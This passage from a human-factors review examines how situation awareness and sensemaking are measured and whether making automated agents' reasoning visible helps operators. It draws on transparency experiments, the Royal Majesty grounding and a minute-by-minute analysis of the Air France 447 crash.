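SAGAT can avoid the circular reasoning Flach described because it measures what operators know separately from how well they perform. If the scores predict performance, awareness is more than another word for success, and if they don't, that counts against the theory. In Endsley's meta-analysis, 89 percent of studies that used objective measures of awareness found that those measures predicted performance. The average correlation was 0.46, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

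*Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) showed that the method made such results almost inevitable. A paper received the highest score if at least one of its correlations between awareness and performance was positive and statistically significant, no matter how many others were not. The average correlation also included only results that were significant or close to it.

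The typical paper had 24 participants and three correlations. If the true correlation is 0.29, a study of that size has a 41 percent chance of finding a significant result in any one comparison. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that at least one of the three is significant is 1 − (1 − 0.41)³, or about 79 percent. The chance is higher for papers with more comparisons. Even if awareness had no relation to performance, a paper with ten independent comparisons would have a 40 percent chance of finding at least one significant result, and so of getting a full score.

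The filter also limited how low the average could be, because it excluded weak correlations. With 24 people, a correlation has to be at least about 0.27 to come close enough to significance to be counted. When Bakdash and colleagues included all 241 correlations from 38 of the same papers, the average fell from 0.46 to 0.29. More than half of the 241 would not have passed the filter.

Endsley selected results on the grounds, reasonably, that not every kind of awareness is relevant to every kind of performance. Knowing the wind speed may not help an officer answer the radio faster, and including such pairs in an average will hide the links that matter. But researchers have to say which pairs are relevant before they see the results. If a correlation counts as relevant because it turned out to be significant, no results could count against the theory, and the reasoning is circular again.

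Endsley and Sasangohar (2025), in *Human factors and ergonomics*, still cite the 89 percent and the 0.46. They say that Bakdash's team ignored the logical links between particular aspects of awareness and particular aspects of performance, and that the 2008 reply "thoroughly debunked" Dekker and Hollnagel. They do not answer the objection that changes the number, which is about selecting significant results.

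Later work supports the lower figure. A meta-analysis led by Bakdash (2021) searched the literature systematically and included 678 correlations from 77 papers, covering ten measures of awareness. The average correlation was 0.26, but individual effects could plausibly range from −0.15 to 0.60. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) pooled 87 studies and also found a moderate positive association with task performance.

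The true figure could be higher or lower than these estimates. Bakdash and colleagues counted 139 results that papers had mentioned without giving numbers, often because the results were not significant. Including them would probably lower the average. However, an inconsistent test makes any real relationship look weaker than it is, so awareness itself may matter more than would appear from the scores.

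A correlation of 0.29 means that awareness scores account for about 8 percent of the variation in performance, compared with 21 percent for a correlation of 0.46. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, an operator in the lower half of a group for awareness would have about a 59 percent chance of also being in the lower half for performance. The chance would be 50 percent with no correlation and 65 percent with a correlation of 0.46. Awareness scores do predict performance, then, and Dekker and Hollnagel were wrong if they meant that nobody could test the idea. But the correlation is too weak for a designer to assume that a display which improves awareness scores will also improve performance. It also doesn't prove that awareness causes good performance, because skilled operators may simply be better at both.

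The prediction is also of little help to a coroner or an accident investigator. A modest average across groups in simulators cannot show that a particular crew crashed because its awareness was low. To avoid circular reasoning, an investigator needs evidence of what the crew believed that does not depend on the outcome. The Royal Majesty's officers left plenty of such evidence in their hourly marks on the chart, which they made before anyone knew that the ship was in danger. These marks served much the same purpose as answers to a SAGAT question, so the NTSB could say what the officers believed without inferring it from the grounding. Dekker's objection still applies to any judgement of blame, because the marks show only that the officers were wrong.

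### How researchers study sensemaking

Sensemaking researchers want to know why an officer believed the ship was on its track, which SAGAT scores cannot show, and they mostly rely on interviews. In the critical decision method, which Gary Klein and his colleagues developed in the 1980s, an experienced person chooses a difficult incident and describes it from beginning to end. The interviewer draws up a timeline and checks it with the person. They then go through it again, stopping at each turning point to discuss what the person noticed, expected and considered doing. In a final pass, the interviewer asks what would have happened if a detail had been different, or what a novice would have missed.

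Roth and colleagues used a related set of interviews to build a large collection of difficult helicopter missions, including the one with the unexpected wall. Interviews like these can reveal cues that no researcher would have thought to ask about. But people tell the story knowing how it ended, and may remember a vague unease as a clear suspicion. They also choose which incident to describe, and tend to choose ones they handled well. Nobody can tell by comparing their stories whether a helicopter commander or a nurse made better sense of events.

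In think-aloud studies, people say what they are thinking while they work, so the results don't depend on what they remember afterwards. But raters then have to decide whether a remark questions a frame or elaborates it, and the raters in the experiments by Sieck and colleagues struggled with this. People also don't say everything they think, and talking may change how they work.

Prediction tasks come closest to producing a score. Researchers stop a scenario, ask people what will happen next and why, and compare the forecasts with what happens. A variant starts with a misleading clue and then adds evidence against it. For example, officers on a simulated ship might first get a false position, then encounter a missing buoy, red lights, a radio call and discoloured water. If one officer changes her mind at the second clue and another at the fourth, the number of clues measures how resistant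 each frame was to change, and the data-frame theory badly needs such measures. But the number applies only to that scenario, because two clues on a ship are not equivalent to two clues in a hospital.

This difference in methods may explain part of the imbalance between the two fields. Roth and colleagues found that situation awareness research had produced the best documented and most widely used new measures of any approach to decision making they reviewed. That makes awareness easier to put into a contract or a test programme, but it isn't evidence that awareness better explains what operators do. Researchers could also combine the methods by following a SAGAT question about the ship's position with questions about how sure the officer is and what else would explain the same signs. These answers would be useful because an officer who is wrong but can name an alternative is much closer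 to recovering than one who can't.

### Whether systems can lose awareness

A third group accepts much of Dekker's criticism but wants to keep the term. *Broken components versus broken systems* (2015) argues in reply that systems, not people, lose situation awareness. It accepts that Dekker would be right to question the whole concept if awareness were something a faulty human component could lose. Its alternative, distributed situation awareness, treats awareness as spread across people and equipment.

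Stanton and colleagues define situation awareness as "activated knowledge for a specific task within a system", which people may hold or devices may capture. An analyst lists the people and devices involved, works out what information each needs at a given stage, and traces how it should pass between them. They don't all need the same information, so the analyst looks for links that failed to deliver what the next person or device required.

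They apply this view to Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. A simple network for the first moments of the emergency might look like this.

| Link | Information needed | What got through |
|---|---|---|
| Speed sensors to flight computers | The airspeed | Readings that disagreed, because ice crystals had blocked the sensors |
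| Flight computers to autopilot | A speed reliable enough to fly by | A signal to disconnect |
| Autopilot to pilots | That it had disconnected, and why | That it had disconnected |
| Flight computers to pilots | The airspeed and other key readings | Unreliable speeds at first |
| Pilots to flight controls | Inputs that would keep the aircraft flying safely | Inputs that led to a stall |

The first row of the table shows that the aircraft lacked a correct airspeed before the pilots did anything. The pilots then did not know why the autopilot had disconnected, which readings had caused it, or what they needed to do with the controls. An investigator who began with the last row would find that the pilots had lost awareness, while one who began with the first would find four earlier links that needed repair and that replacing the pilots would not have fixed.

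Endsley answers that only a mind can be aware. A sensor or display holds information, but that information doesn't help the operator until someone perceives and understands it. Her model already includes equipment design among the factors that affect awareness, and it also covers teams. Much of this is again a dispute about words. If Stanton and colleagues replaced "awareness" with "information" in their definition, Endsley could accept nearly all of their account of flight 447. Her usage is clearer because it separates what the equipment registers from what the operator knows, a difference that led to the grounding of the Royal Majesty.

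The network is also an incomplete explanation, because other crews had lost their airspeed readings in similar aircraft and kept control. The first four rows therefore cannot account for the fifth without considering what the pilots understood and how they came to understand it. The approach is also open to hindsight bias, since an analyst who draws the network after a crash already knows which information was crucial. The analyst must also decide what counts as part of the system. Stanton and colleagues mention that cabin crew, air traffic control, other aircraft and whole organisations could be included, and each addition spreads responsibility further.

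They recommend choosing a model of individual, team or system awareness to suit the problem, and do not claim that their approach should replace the others. SAGAT is more useful for choosing between two displays, because it produces scores that researchers can compare. A network is better for finding faults between devices. Researchers could have frozen a simulation of the Royal Majesty's bridge repeatedly without finding that the autopilot ignored the receiver's "invalid" marker, because no one would have thought to ask an officer about it.

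## Whether showing operators more of a system improves their understanding

Designers add reasons, predictions and uncertainty to displays to help operators understand the system, but few experiments test directly whether this works. In most experiments, a software agent recommends a plan, and researchers count how often people accept its good advice and reject its bad advice. This measures performance rather than understanding, because people can choose well without knowing why the agent recommended something, or choose badly even when they do know. A display may also change how much people trust the agent, or how hard they feel they are working, without changing what they know. Much of the disagreement about transparency comes from failing to separate performance, understanding, trust and perceived workload.

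### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016) reports one of the clearest favourable results. Participants directed several kinds of unmanned vehicle while an agent offered a preferred plan and a second choice for each mission. Each participant completed eight missions with each of three displays. In three of every eight missions, the preferred plan was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions. The basic display gave only the plan. The second added the agent's reasons, in text and in a diagram of factors such as speed and coverage. The third also marked what the agent was unsure of, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed.

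*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence science agency, reports that showing operators the system's reasons raised correct acceptances by 11 percentage points, to 87 percent, and correct rejections by 12 points, to 67 percent. Also showing uncertainty raised correct rejections from 67 to 81 percent, but raised correct acceptances by only 2 points, which was not significant. Each person saw three wrong plans per display, so this last gain in rejections means rejecting about 2.4 of them instead of 2.

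Signal detection theory separates two possible causes of such changes. Sensitivity (*d*′) measures how well people tell good advice from bad. Bias (*c*) measures how inclined they are to agree, whether the advice is good or bad, and a negative value means they lean towards agreeing.

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

*H* is the proportion of good advice that people accept, *F* is the proportion of bad advice they accept, and *z* converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard bell curve. Mercado's percentages give these approximate values.

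| Display | Good advice accepted (*H*) | Bad advice accepted (*F*) | Sensitivity (*d*′) | Bias (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 45% | 0.83 | −0.29 |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 33% | 1.57 | −0.34 |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 19% | 2.10 | −0.17 |

People became better at telling good advice from bad at each step. Seeing reasons alone made them slightly more inclined to agree with the advice, and seeing uncertainty made them less inclined. The values are rough because they come from group averages, but the distinction between judging advice well and being inclined to agree with it helps explain a later experiment, in which people became better at telling good advice from bad but still accepted just as much bad advice.

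In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students each chose the best vehicle for 200 missions, with help from a program that was right 75 percent of the time. For half the missions, they saw how much importance the program gave to each factor. For the other half, they also saw which vehicle it rated better on each factor, with bar charts of its calculations. With the fuller display, they made correct decisions faster and accepted more of the good advice, but they did not reject more of the bad advice. Their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell good advice from bad, rose only because they accepted more good advice, and they became more inclined to agree with the program.

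The fuller display did contain the evidence participants needed. For example, if the program overlooked rain on a vehicle's route, the rain symbol was missing from the chart, but participants had to compare the chart with the map to notice. Even then, the error didn't prove the recommendation wrong, because in some missions the program made a mistake and still recommended the right vehicle. Following a finished calculation is easier than checking it, and when a program is usually right, following it usually leads to the right choice.

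Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, found that participants with a more transparent display checked the automation's advice less, and their decisions were no more accurate. Checking meant using a calculator, with a financial penalty each time. When more money depended on a decision, participants checked more and were more likely to reject bad advice, but they also reported a higher workload. The researchers count the drop in checking as a benefit, since people reached equally good decisions with less effort. That is reasonable as long as the display is right, but an operator who has got out of the habit of checking is in a worse position when it is wrong.

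How reliable people expect the automation to be may also matter. The 2024 article describes an experiment by Gegoff and colleagues in which participants knew in advance how reliable the automation would be. More transparency helped them reject bad advice from the less reliable version but not from the more reliable one. The article also cites a 2021 study led by Bhaskara, in which more transparency made people worse at rejecting bad advice and at telling it from good advice.

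*Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* gave people either 25 or 12 seconds to make the same kind of decision. Transparency made their choices more accurate, but it did not make up for the harm from the shorter limit.

### When one more line of text makes decisions worse

In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) found that an extra piece of information could undo most of the benefit of an agent giving reasons for its suggestions. Sixty participants each guided a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated city while watching camera feeds for hostile targets and answering messages. Over three missions, the agent suggested 18 detours, six of them wrong. Icons on the map and messages from a commander gave every participant enough information to identify the wrong ones.

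The participants were in three groups of 20. For one group, the agent only recommended a change of route. For the second, it also gave a reason, such as dense fog in the area. For the third, it gave both a reason and the age of the report the recommendation was based on, such as one hour.

| Average result | No reason | Reason | Reason and age of report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted (out of 6) | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
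| Correct decisions (out of 18) | 14.10 | 15.70 | 14.70 |
| Trust rating (12 to 84) | 58.55 | 54.40 | 61.60 |
| Awareness: perception | 1.35 | 0.10 | 3.85 |
| Awareness: comprehension | 11.40 | 13.15 | 11.20 |
| Awareness: projection | 1.90 | 3.85 | 6.15 |

Showing a short reason reduced wrong acceptances by almost two-thirds, but adding the age of the report reversed most of that reduction. The total number of correct decisions varied less and did not differ significantly between the two groups that saw reasons.

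Wright and colleagues suggest both ambiguity and information overload as explanations for this, and ambiguity is the more convincing. Overload is a poor explanation because the addition was only a few words long, and the group that saw it reported less time pressure and frustration than the group that saw only reasons. Nobody had told participants whether a six-hour-old report was still good, so the extra line raised a doubt they could not resolve, and many left the decision to the agent. In Mercado's experiment, by contrast, the display named what the agent was unsure about, so people knew what to look into.

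The 2024 experiment tested a third way of expressing doubt. Half of its participants also saw a label showing whether the program was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they knew meant 90 and 60 percent. When the label showed lower confidence, they rejected more bad advice but also more good advice, and the label brought no overall gain. A general confidence level seems to change how willing people are to agree without helping them identify wrong advice.

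In a second experiment by Wright's team, participants saw information about the suggested detour as well as the current route. The agent's reasons then had little effect on how often people accepted its wrong suggestions, and differences between individuals mattered more. When people can see the relevant facts, an agent's explanation may help them less.

### What people know about the situation

Neither Mercado's experiment nor the 2024 one measured situation awareness, so their evidence about understanding is indirect. Wright's team measured it with questions that appeared as messages from headquarters during the missions. The group that saw the age of the report scored highest on perception, but accepted more than twice as many wrong suggestions as the group that saw only reasons. Projection scores tended to rise with each addition to the display, while comprehension scores, which an explanation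 ought to improve most, did not differ significantly.

One reason for the mismatch is that the questions were mostly about the convoy and its surroundings. In Endsley's terms for work with AI, they tested awareness of the task, but participants also need awareness of the agent to reject a bad suggestion. A participant could know which threats lay ahead and still misjudge how much to rely on an old report.

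The result of an Army study of a robot that accompanies a squad of soldiers also depends on which questions were asked. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) divided 45 college students into three groups. Group 1 saw only the robot's current condition, with coloured icons for resources such as its battery. Group 2 also saw zones on the map where shelling, radio jamming or rough ground might affect the robot. Group 3 saw the same zones with their uncertainty marked, and a forecast of the robot's condition at the end of the route. Participants monitored the robot through six scenarios and answered eight kinds of question.

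The study's abstract reports no significant differences in awareness, but the full results include one. Three of the questions, including why the robot's resources had fallen, were about information that group 1's display did not show, so the researchers considered them unfair to that group and left them out of the comparison of all three groups. They also dropped a fourth question for statistical reasons. On the remaining four, a combined test found a significant difference (*p* = 0.014), but the groups' average scores were almost the same, at 78, 78 and 76 percent, and none of the follow-up comparisons was significant. Groups 2 and 3 did not differ when the researchers compared them on a wider set of questions.

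The three omitted questions covered most of what operators were supposed to learn from transparency. On the question of why resources had fallen, groups 2 and 3 scored 86 and 79 percent, while group 1 scored 31 percent. That gap is hard to interpret too, because the right answer for group 1 would have been "I don't know". A test limited to questions that everyone can answer from their display cannot detect the main benefit of a fuller display, but a test that includes other questions may show only that people can read what is on their display. A fairer test would use a question whose answer isn't stated on any display, such as whether the robot should take a different path, and compare how well each group works it out.

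Selkowitz and colleagues got better results in a later experiment with a similar robot. According to Bhaskara, people who saw the robot's reasons and predictions scored higher on SAGAT, a test that freezes a simulation to ask questions about it. The benefit disappeared when the display also showed uncertainty, whereas in Mercado's experiment showing uncertainty had helped people reject bad plans. Mercado's participants had to decide whether to follow a plan, so it was useful to know what the agent was unsure of. Selkowitz's participants only had to keep track of the robot and watch for a target, so the uncertainty information gave them more to read without helping them do either.

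### Navigators, reactor crews and pilots

Most of these participants were students, who may gain more or less from a display than people who know the job. Van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, includes an experiment with 34 navigators who supervised a collision-avoidance system for ships. More transparency improved their situation awareness and performance and had no effect on mental workload. This is some of the best evidence that transparency can improve understanding, because the participants were trained for the work and the experiment measured their understanding separately from their performance.

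Van de Merwe also took the unusual step of observing and interviewing 11 navigators before designing their display, to find out what information they needed to avoid a collision, and then refined the displays in workshops with five navigators. Navigators were therefore likely to use the information that was added. In Wright's study, nobody had established what participants would do with the age of a report.

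The kind of automation also matters. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full nuclear power plant simulator. Two dealt with automation that acts on individual pieces of equipment, such as interlocks, which prevent unsafe combinations of actions. Making this automation visible improved the crews' performance. The third experiment found no such benefit for automation that carried out whole procedures and had dedicated displays.

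The experiments do not establish which of these changes mattered. An operator who learns that an interlock is blocking a valve knows at once why the valve won't open. A procedure has many steps and conditions, so seeing the current step explains less. But crews may also have found information on separate displays harder to use. Under either explanation, the Royal Majesty's receiver was more like an interlock. It had one hidden change of state, and these results suggest that showing it clearly would have been worthwhile.

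The strongest case against transparency comes from a US Army experiment by Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), reported in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*. They tested 24 Army aviators with an average of about 2,600 flying hours. The aviators did four tasks at once on a computer: responding to lights, retuning a radio, keeping a drifting circle on a target and balancing fuel between tanks. A program estimated their workload from the tasks in progress. When the estimate rose too high, the program either took over one of the tasks (a forced handoff) or suggested that the aviator hand it over (a voluntary one).

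The transparent display had one additional panel, which showed the workload estimate and the thresholds for turning automation on and off, and gave the aviator some control over how the program made its decisions. The opaque display had only a set of switches. The panel showed when the automation might take over a task, but not how well it was doing a task it had taken over, which an aviator might have found more useful.

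The averages in Vogl and colleagues' report support only part of their conclusion that transparent displays increased workload, that opaque ones gave better comprehension and projection, and that aircraft should use opaque displays by default.

| Average score | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception (0 to 1) | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
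| Comprehension (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Self-rated workload (0 to 100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Multitasking efficiency (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |

Comprehension was better with the opaque display, mainly when handoffs were forced. Projection was much better with the transparent display, and the difference was highly significant. Unless the averages in the table are wrong, the report reverses this second finding. Its opposite conclusion seems to come from a combined score on which the opaque display did well. Projection had a negative weight in that score, so a high score goes with worse projection.

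The claim about workload has a similar problem. The aviators' own ratings hardly differed between the displays. Only two individual measures differed significantly, multitasking efficiency and performance on the lights, and the averages for both look better with the transparent display. The researchers had reversed these scores so that a higher number meant more workload, which may have caused the confusion. Eye-tracking provides better evidence of a drawback. With the panel on the screen, aviators looked back less often at the fuel tanks and the moving circle, which needed the most regular attention.

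The handoffs affected comprehension more than the display did. Pilots scored much higher when they made the decision themselves, whichever display they had. However, one comprehension question was about which jobs had recently been automated, and people naturally remember what they have just automated themselves. One projection question was about how many seconds remained until the next request for a workload rating, which is a poor test of whether a pilot can foresee what the automation will do. The experiment therefore gives little support for hiding information from pilots, though it is a reasonable warning about adding a panel to an already busy screen.

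### Trust and workload

Trust often rises with transparency, but that isn't always an improvement. In the 2024 experiment, people who saw the program's calculations trusted it more and were more inclined to agree with it, but they didn't reject more of its bad advice. In Wright's study, the group that saw only reasons accepted the fewest wrong suggestions but gave the lowest trust ratings, so judging the displays by trust would have ranked the most effective one last. The agent was wrong a third of the time, so lower trust better matched its reliability.

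Findings also differ on which information raises trust. Bhaskara reports that trust rose in Mercado's experiment only when the display included uncertainty. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) found that adding uncertainty did not raise trust further (*Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*). In the squad-robot study, trust rose over the session only in group 2, which saw the zones but no uncertainty, and the differences between groups were not significant. For Vogl's aviators, transparency did not significantly affect trust, but voluntary handoffs increased it.

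People do not necessarily like the displays that help them. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) tested another interface for directing unmanned vehicles and found that it seemed less usable to participants when it showed uncertainty, although their performance improved. Wright's participants likewise rated the version that gave only reasons least usable. Designers who choose a display by asking people which they prefer could easily pick the less helpful one.

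The evidence on workload is more consistent. Workload did not increase significantly for Mercado's participants, Wright's participants, the students with the squad robot or the navigators, although researchers often predicted that reading more information would be harder work. In the 2024 experiment, workload fell slightly. This is probably because an explanation saves people some of the effort of working things out themselves.

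However, many of these tasks gave people time to read. Wright's simulation paused once a participant had acknowledged a suggestion, and the students in the 2024 experiment had up to 25 seconds and nothing else to do. An operator handling an emergency has neither advantage. Ratings can also miss strain that other measures detect, as the aviators' eye movements suggest. These results therefore show that people can use extra information without strain when conditions allow, but not whether they can do so in an emergency, which designers of cockpits and control rooms need to know.

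### Why the reviews disagree

Reviews of these experiments have reached different conclusions. Bhaskara published an early review, and van de Merwe's thesis includes a larger one. *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023) and *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* (Rajabiyazdi, 2023) combine results statistically.

| Synthesis | Evidence | Conclusion |
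|---|---|---|
| Bhaskara | 5 experiments | An agent's reasons generally improve performance, but adding still more information sometimes makes it worse |
| Van de Merwe's thesis | 17 experiments | Promising effects on awareness and performance, without extra workload, when people respond to an agent's proposals or supervise it |
| Sargent and colleagues | Meta-analysis | More accurate use of automation, without slower decisions or higher workload, according to the 2024 article |
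| Rajabiyazdi | Meta-analysis of 10 studies | No basis for concluding that transparency improves task performance on average |

Rajabiyazdi's result can be consistent with the others, because failing to establish an average benefit is different from finding that there is none. The question was whether transparency would help on average across all comparable studies, including ones that nobody has run yet. If the effect varies between settings, ten studies may be too few to answer that, even if transparency clearly helps in some of them.

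A formula shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that *k* studies are equally precise, that chance error in each has variance *v*, and that the true effect varies between studies with variance *τ*². The standard error of the average effect is then

√[(*τ*² + *v*) / *k*]

Consider an example with invented numbers, not Rajabiyazdi's, in which ten studies show an average benefit of 0.30 standard deviations. Each has *v* = 0.08, which is typical of an experiment with about 50 people in two groups. If the true effect is the same everywhere, *τ* is zero and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.48, which is clear evidence of a benefit. If *τ* is 0.5, the interval runs from about −0.06 to 0.66, and the researcher cannot conclude that there is an average benefit. A reviewer who reads the same ten studies one by one might still fairly describe the trend as positive.

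The effect is likely to vary because "transparency" covers very different additions. In these experiments it has meant a sentence about fog, the age of a report, a bar chart of a calculation, a map of danger zones, the state of an interlock and a graph of the pilot's own workload. Labels such as "high transparency" hide these differences. Bhaskara notes that the highest level in Mercado's experiment added uncertainty, while the highest level in Wright's added only the age of a report. Averaging the two results would not show the effect of either addition.

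The tasks differ just as much. An explanation has a clear use when someone has to accept or reject a plan, and most of the favourable results come from such tasks. It is less obviously useful to someone who is only monitoring a robot, or doing three other jobs by hand. The review in van de Merwe's thesis found that results varied with the task, the type of agent, and whether the extra information appeared in the operator's main display or elsewhere.

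Conclusions also depend on which outcome a reviewer counts. The 2024 experiment found benefits for overall accuracy, speed and trust, but not for rejecting bad advice. When a system is nearly always right, its operator has few chances to reject bad advice, but those may be when the operator is most needed. Reviews that combine accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice in one measure of accuracy can therefore report a benefit that comes entirely from people agreeing with the system more often.

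Even a clear gain in accuracy may not come from understanding the agent better. A display that explains a recommendation also gives people more facts about the task, and they might choose just as well from those facts without the recommendation. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues tried to separate these effects by testing additional information and recommendations independently. More experiments need this comparison before researchers can credit transparency with improving people's understanding of the agent.

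The experiments also leave out failures like the one on the Royal Majesty, where the autopilot was working from a false position. In Mercado's, Wright's and the 2024 experiments, participants could find evidence of the agent's errors in a message, on a map or in the agent's charts.

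## How operators recover when automation does something unexpected

In a cockpit or on a ship's bridge, the first sign of trouble is often an automation surprise, when the automation does something nobody expected. These surprises test the two accounts of understanding better than most experiments on displays, because an operator who only lacks information should recover soon after the information appears, while one who holds the wrong explanation may not. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) lists loss of situation awareness and failure to revise an assessment as separate problems.

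### Surprises in ordinary flying

Sarter and Woods studied automation surprises in airline cockpits in the 1990s. De Boer and Dekker summarise the pattern in *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017). The automation acts without a command just before and gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next, and the crew's mental model of it has gaps. The crew then discovers the problem from the aircraft's behaviour, sometimes too late.

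Automation can surprise operators even when it is not broken. Dekker (2009), in *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, treats the crash of a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 near Amsterdam that year as an automation surprise. A faulty altimeter had led the autothrottle to cut power as if the aircraft were about to touch down. The autothrottle, like the autopilot on the Royal Majesty, worked as its designers intended.

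Most automation surprises end harmlessly. De Boer and Hurts surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots for *Automation surprise* and estimated that each had about three a year. In 90 percent of cases the aircraft never entered an undesired state, and only one case led to damage. Each pilot would therefore have an event worth reporting roughly once every three years. One pilot described programming a new approach and watching the aircraft turn back towards the start of it. He was surprised for a fraction of a second, but he knew why it had happened. Pilots usually recover this way, because they already have an explanation that fits what the aircraft did.

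### Air France flight 447, minute by minute

In June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, over the Atlantic, and the pilots never found a way to recover. The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reconstructed the flight from recorders that searchers found 23 months later, and published its final report in 2012.

The captain had left for his rest a few minutes before the trouble began. The co-pilot flying from the right seat had 807 hours on the aircraft type, and the co-pilot monitoring him had 4,479. They were cruising at 35,000 feet at night, in light turbulence.

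A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when its angle to the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, is too steep. The pilot has to lower the nose to recover. The aircraft's cockpit had no display of the angle of attack. The flight computers normally prevent a stall, but when they lost reliable airspeed data, they switched to a mode called alternate law, which removed that protection.

| Time (UTC) | Aircraft and displays | Crew |
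|---|---|---|
| 02:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects, then the automatic thrust. The aircraft rolls right. The left airspeed display drops from about 275 to 60 knots. The stall warning sounds briefly, twice. | The flying pilot says "I have the controls" and makes a nose-up, left input. |
| 02:10:16 | The nose rises to 11° within ten seconds. | The monitoring pilot says "we've lost the speeds" and starts reading out fault messages in no clear order. |
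| By 02:10:36 | The aircraft climbs to about 37,000 feet. The left airspeed becomes valid again, at 223 knots. | The monitoring pilot says they are climbing and asks several times to descend. The flying pilot lowers the nose somewhat. |
| 02:10:51 | The stall warning starts again and sounds for 54 seconds. | The flying pilot selects full thrust and makes nose-up inputs. The monitoring pilot is calling the captain. |
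| About 02:11:06 | The three airspeed displays agree, at 185 knots. The aircraft peaks at about 38,000 feet. | The nose-up inputs continue. |
| 02:11:37 | The aircraft is stalled and rolling. | The monitoring pilot takes control. The flying pilot takes it back almost at once without saying so. |
| 02:11:42 | The aircraft is near 35,000 feet, falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. The airspeeds become invalid and the stall warning stops. | The captain returns. |
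| 02:12:02 | The engines are near idle. | The flying pilot says "I have no more displays". About 15 seconds later he lowers the nose, and the stall warning returns. |
| 02:13:32 | The aircraft approaches 10,000 feet. | The flying pilot calls out the height. Soon both pilots are moving their sidesticks at once. |
| 02:14:28 | The recording ends, with the nose 16° up. | |

The sequence lasted four minutes and 23 seconds, and the aircraft left its safe flying range within the first minute. Neither co-pilot identified the stall. The BEA thought that by the time the captain had taken in the scene, only an extremely purposeful crew that understood the situation could perhaps have recovered.

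### Flight 447 as lost awareness

Endsley's three levels cover much of this. At the level of perception, the pilots lacked some information and may have missed more. One pilot cannot easily see what the other is doing with the sidestick, so the monitoring pilot did not realise at first how hard his colleague was pulling the nose up. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot's disconnection and the long stall warning. The BEA cites research in which busy pilots favoured what they saw over what they heard, and nothing on the displays specifically confirmed the spoken stall warning.

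At the level of comprehension, the pilots knew they had lost airspeed data but did not connect this with the procedure for unreliable airspeed. The fault display gave them little help because it listed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot, although the computers had detected that the airspeeds disagreed. A crew reading it could easily have thought several systems were failing.

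The failure of projection was that neither pilot foresaw what the climb would do to their speed. An aircraft that climbs faster than its engines can sustain pays for the height with speed. If thrust exactly balances drag, the speed after a climb of height *h* is

*v*₂ = √(*v*₁² − 2*gh*)

where *v*₁ is the speed before the climb and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. The aircraft began at roughly 240 metres per second and climbed about 3,000 feet, or 914 metres, which gives a final speed of about 199 metres per second. The climb alone would therefore have cost a sixth of its speed. The real loss was greater, partly because the engines were initially producing less thrust than level flight required. A pilot who understood this could have inferred from the altimeter that the aircraft was slowing down, even with every airspeed display blank.

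After these failures, the BEA asked regulators to consider requiring an angle-of-attack display and criticised the lack of a clear message about the airspeeds. But missing information explains the crew's response in the first 30 seconds better than in the next 60. The left airspeed display was wrong for only 29 seconds. For about half a minute after 02:11:06, all three airspeeds agreed while a synthetic voice repeated "stall", and the flying pilot kept the nose up. The altitude and pitch displays worked throughout.

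### Flight 447 as a failure to find a new frame

The BEA thought the pilot flying might have believed the aircraft was going too fast. He reduced thrust just before the long stall warning. Later he said "I have the impression we have speed", moved the thrust levers to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes. The fault display had given him a maximum speed but no minimum. In cruise, the aircraft had also been only about ten knots below its upper speed limit, much closer than it was to the lower one.

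Much of what he saw, heard and felt would have fitted this frame.

| Cue | If the aircraft is stalling | If the aircraft is too fast |
|---|---|---|
| The airframe shakes | A normal sign of a stall | Expected, because pilots' theory lessons wrongly linked shaking with overspeed on this aircraft |
| The stall warning sounds | True | A false alarm |
| The steering bars on the display ask for nose-up | Wrong, so ignore them | A reason to keep the nose up |
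| The warning returns when the nose drops | The sensors are giving usable data again | Another false alarm, or a sign that lowering the nose is a mistake |
| The aircraft falls quickly with its nose up | Expected | Hard to explain |

The fourth row describes an especially misleading feature of the design. When measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the angle-of-attack data as invalid and the stall warning stopped. If the pilot then correctly lowered the nose, the data became valid and the warning started again. On at least two occasions, the flying pilot seems to have responded by raising the nose, which silenced the warning.

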